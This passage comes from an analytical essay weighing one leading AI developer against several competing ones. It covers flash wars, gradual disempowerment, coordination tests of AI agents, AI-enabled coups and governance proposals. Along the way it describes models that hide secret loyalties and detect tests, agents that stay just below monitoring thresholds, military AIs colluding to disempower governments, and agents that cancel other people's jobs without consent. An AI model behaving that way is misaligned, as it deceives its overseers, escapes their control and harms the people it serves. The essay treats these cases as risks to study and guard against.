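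Well-armed rivals of equal strength could also destroy each other by accident. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a "flash war" between two countries that use AI to watch each other's weapons. Each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked, and one system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Having people make the final decision doesn't help if the system gives them false information. If each country's system had a 1% chance each year of causing such a war, the chance of a war within 30 years would be 45% with two countries and 78% with five.

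Competition could harm people even without a war. In another of Critch's stories, companies adopt AI software that manages their staff. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly all automate, and they increasingly trade with each other. People get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that anyone has harmed them. Countries with strict rules lose business to more lenient ones and relax their own. By the time people realise the companies are using up farmland, water and oxygen, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.

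Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and it ends the same way. Competitive pressure produces the result whichever company or AI takes each step, so correcting a single AI would change little.

An AI serving its company's shareholders could still help destroy the air they breathe, because they bear only part of the damage their company does. Suppose each of ten companies can gain 10 by polluting, which causes 20 of damage shared equally among the owners of all ten. Each company's owners are better off by 8 if it pollutes, whatever the others do, yet if all ten pollute, every group of owners ends up 10 worse off than if none did. There is some evidence that software behaves like this. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more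 than the competitive price without communicating.

Governments can ban pollution and price-fixing, so Critch's story requires them to fail too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why they might. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live off oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies and relied on AI police would be in a similar position, even if every AI did as it was told. States that insisted on human soldiers and officials would be weaker than rivals that used AI, so they would have reason to switch to AI as well.

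Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can corrupt each other as well as correct each other's failures. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth to influence both laws and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also cause trouble in another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they become more dependent on it at a time when it needs them less.

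Only part of this argument counts against having several developers. Competition would speed up the change, but a government that bought all its AI from one company would have just as little need for its citizens' work.

### What happens when everyone has their own agent?

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested how well AI agents share resources when each serves a different person, in *Worse Together*. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings and compared a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each person had a separate agent. Teammates could usually message each other, but the researchers also tested teams without messaging.

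In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI use that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers each wanted a change included in a software release, but there wasn't time for every change. In a third, urgent patients contacted a fully booked clinic, which had to move routine appointments to make room. The results for Claude Opus 5 were:

| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | Separate agents with messages |
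|---|---|---|---|
| AI budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked travel together, and one person had a special request. A single agent fulfilled the request about twice as often as a team did. Without messages, the Opus 5 teams sharing an AI budget achieved only 7% of the best possible value.

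When Paliskara and colleagues increased the number of agents sharing a budget from 4 to 16, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, but Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a good group result could hide mistreatment of some members. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's.

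Teams did much better when they were better organised. In the budget setting, teams of four and eight Claude agents outperformed a single agent once they had a leader that ranked jobs by value. In the software setting, Opus 5 agents needed no leader once they all knew the order of priority. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent.

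These results are better evidence for good coordination than for rule by one agent. The single agent was trying to serve everyone, and people could not count on a company that had beaten all its rivals to do the same. The scenarios also involved sharing budgets and appointments rather than competing for survival. But somebody had to supply the leader, the priorities or the instructions, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that unplanned systems may have nobody to do this.

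### What one developer could do with its power

A single developer would not be racing anyone, but its mistakes could affect everyone. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists dangers of concentrating AI in one organisation. The organisation's leaders could make their own values permanent, and the prospect of so much power would attract ruthless people. It would probably test its AI less thoroughly than many outsiders would. Rivals who expected it to take over might attack first, which is the threat that mutual assured AI malfunction relies on.

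The organisation's leaders could also seize power from their own government. *AI-enabled coups* observes that even dictators currently depend on other people, such as soldiers and civil servants. If a plot needed the help of 100 officials, and each independently had a 95% chance of cooperating, the chance that all of them cooperated would be only 0.6%. But 100 copies of an AI secretly loyal to the plotter would all cooperate.

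A human coup could also help a misaligned AI take control. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. People who fear misalignment therefore have reason to fear concentrated power too, though not necessarily as much as they fear a race.

### Misalignment or misuse?

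The choice depends partly on which danger is more likely. The table compares three situations using invented numbers. The second column gives the chance of a disaster from misaligned AI, and the third gives the chance that someone seizes power if there is no such disaster.

| Situation | Disaster from misalignment | Seizure of power otherwise | Chance of one or the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clear leader | 10% | 20% | 28% |
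| Several developers racing | 25% | 5% | 29% |
| Several developers with an agreement to slow down | 15% | 5% | 19% |

With these numbers, a race is about as dangerous as a single leader. Someone who thinks alignment is twice as difficult would double the figures in the second column. The totals for the first two rows would then be 36% and 53%, and a single leader would look much safer. Someone who thinks a coup is more likely would favour several developers. Forethought's estimate of the chance of rule by a few people assumes that alignment succeeds, so it doesn't settle whether one leader or several developers would be safer.

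The third row looks best only if the agreement works. People who expect rivals to cheat are choosing between the first two rows. People who expect inspections to work have a good reason to keep several developers without accepting a race between them.

Misaligned AIs might also undo the benefits of having several developers. Cotra warns that the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries, if trained in similar ways, might cooperate to disempower both governments even if their goals differed. People would then have taken on the extra risk of a race without the protection that having several developers was supposed to provide.

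Deliberately keeping companies level is therefore hard to justify without an agreement that slows them all down. This doesn't mean governments should help one company get ahead, because a leader without rivals would need other restraints, and nobody has shown these would work.

### Sell the best model and make it obey the law

Cotra suggests two restraints on a leading company. The first would require the company to let anyone buy any model it uses internally. This would restore some parity between the company and everyone else, because auditors, police and rival companies could use an equally capable AI. It wouldn't create a second developer, although rivals could train their own models on answers from the leader's best model.

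The company could still run far more copies than any customer, or charge more than anyone could afford. The rule would also make staged releases difficult. A company that wanted to give selected defenders a head start with a powerful hacking model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, would have to stop using the model internally in the meantime.

The company could evade the rule by hiding a model, and the government could undo it by making the best models secret. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's post, thinks governments are more likely to partly or fully nationalise AI companies and control the release of models.

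Cotra's second proposal is to require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Companies would also need internal controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training a model to behave differently. The AI would then have some independence from its owner and could refuse to help with a coup, as a soldier can refuse an illegal order, even if no other AI had similar ability.

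Anyone who could secretly retrain the model or change the law could undo this protection. A parliament controlled by one party might legalise what the AI had previously refused to do. If every government department used the same model, a single misreading of the law could affect them all. Obedience to the law would also not prevent gradual disempowerment, which can happen without anyone breaking the law.

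Both proposals need an outside body to verify that companies comply. For the first, inspectors would have to know about every model the company was using. For the second, they would have to find loyalties that a model might reveal only in rare situations. If a secret loyalty appeared in one situation out of 10,000, then 1,000 random tests would have a 10% chance of finding it, and 10,000 tests would have a 63% chance. A model that detected the tests could hide the loyalty completely, so inspectors would also need records of how the company trained the model.

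A company can limit what voluntary inspectors publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. Giving inspectors legal powers would solve that problem, but the government that appointed the inspectors could also replace them. A head of state planning a coup would then only need to control the inspectorate as well as the company.

### Divide control within a joint project

Countries could instead merge their efforts and divide power within a single project. In the example with five hostile teams, merging them into two would lower the risk of disaster from 80% to 50%, and merging them into one would eliminate it. However, the single project would have no outside rival to restrain it.

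Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* sets out a plan for an international project with a monopoly on developing AGI (artificial general intelligence), which usually means an AI that can do any task people routinely do. The project's rules would make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

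The United States would run the project day to day, while other countries would influence a fairly small number of decisions. Forethought hopes that limiting their role would make the plan less bureaucratic and more acceptable to the United States. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so the other members could block it only on decisions that needed a larger majority. If a decision needed two-thirds, the United States would need support from members with about 15% of the votes.

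This arrangement gives up having several developers, but the AI still has several overseers who are somewhat independent of one another. They are comparably powerful only if the other members can actually stop the United States, and votes alone don't give them that power. They might hold some of the chips, or digital keys that the project's computers need to run the model. But the keys would protect them only as long as the United States couldn't copy the model and run it elsewhere.

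The host country is therefore the member most able to undo the arrangement, and a rapid increase in capability would make this easier. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* describes a scenario in which the first AGI project quickly builds an army, disarms other countries without bloodshed and stops them from developing superintelligence. The people controlling the project could then choose whether to give power back.

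A company could divide power internally in similar ways. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best AI with several groups. More people could then notice and resist a plot, but the company's managers could end the sharing unless the law prevented them.

### Buy from several suppliers

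Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A government would then still use several independent AIs, even if one company led the market.

How much it would help to keep several developers level depends on what each AI controls. Suppose a government has three suppliers, and each has an independent 5% chance of hiding a secret loyalty in its AI. If a military order needed approval from all three AIs, the chance that all three were disloyal would be one in 8,000. But if each AI controlled its own part of the army, and any part was strong enough to stage a coup, the chance that at least one was disloyal would be about 14%, compared with 5% for a single supplier, so adding suppliers would make a coup more likely.

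Variety can also mean using weaker AI. If one developer's AI were far better than the others, officials would be tempted to use it for everything, and generals might argue that anything else would leave the country exposed. The government could therefore undo the protection variety gives by choosing the best product each time. The suppliers could also undo it by merging or building on the same model.

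### A market with limits on power

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think AGI might first emerge from many specialised agents working together, none of which is an AGI by itself. For example, one agent might find a company's accounts, another extract the figures and a third analyse them. Testing each agent separately could miss what the group can do, so Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for the market in which the agents work.

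Every agent would have a permanent identity linked to a legal owner, and tamper-proof records would show what it had done. Agents would deposit money before taking on risky work and lose it if they behaved maliciously or negligently. Only controlled channels would connect the market to the open internet and to critical infrastructure. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if something went wrong.

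Some of these rules would directly limit concentration. If a group of agents began to monopolise computing power, or one agent began creating new agents unusually quickly, the market could isolate them and restrict their resources. Governments could also tax excessive accumulations of computing power. These measures would restore parity, and monitoring for collusion would help keep the agents independent. The plan assumes there are many agents to begin with.

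The market's rules would also have to withstand commercial pressure. Thorough safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless agents could drive out careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but acknowledge that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate. Agents might also learn to stay just below the thresholds that trigger restrictions, so the market's operators would keep some thresholds secret.

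The market's rules can't restrain an agent that stays outside it. A company could keep its most powerful AI out of the market and use it to develop weapons or better AI. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations govern under shared rules, and agents on the open internet, where nobody has authority over the whole system. The market that Tomašev and colleagues describe needs at least shared rules.

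Whoever controlled the market's central systems could disable these protections or turn them against everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people or a group of agents might capture these systems. They want several independent bodies to have the authority to investigate the market and intervene. But the agents may trade too quickly for people to follow, so these bodies would need AI help. If they all used the leading developer's model, they could all miss the same attempt to take control.
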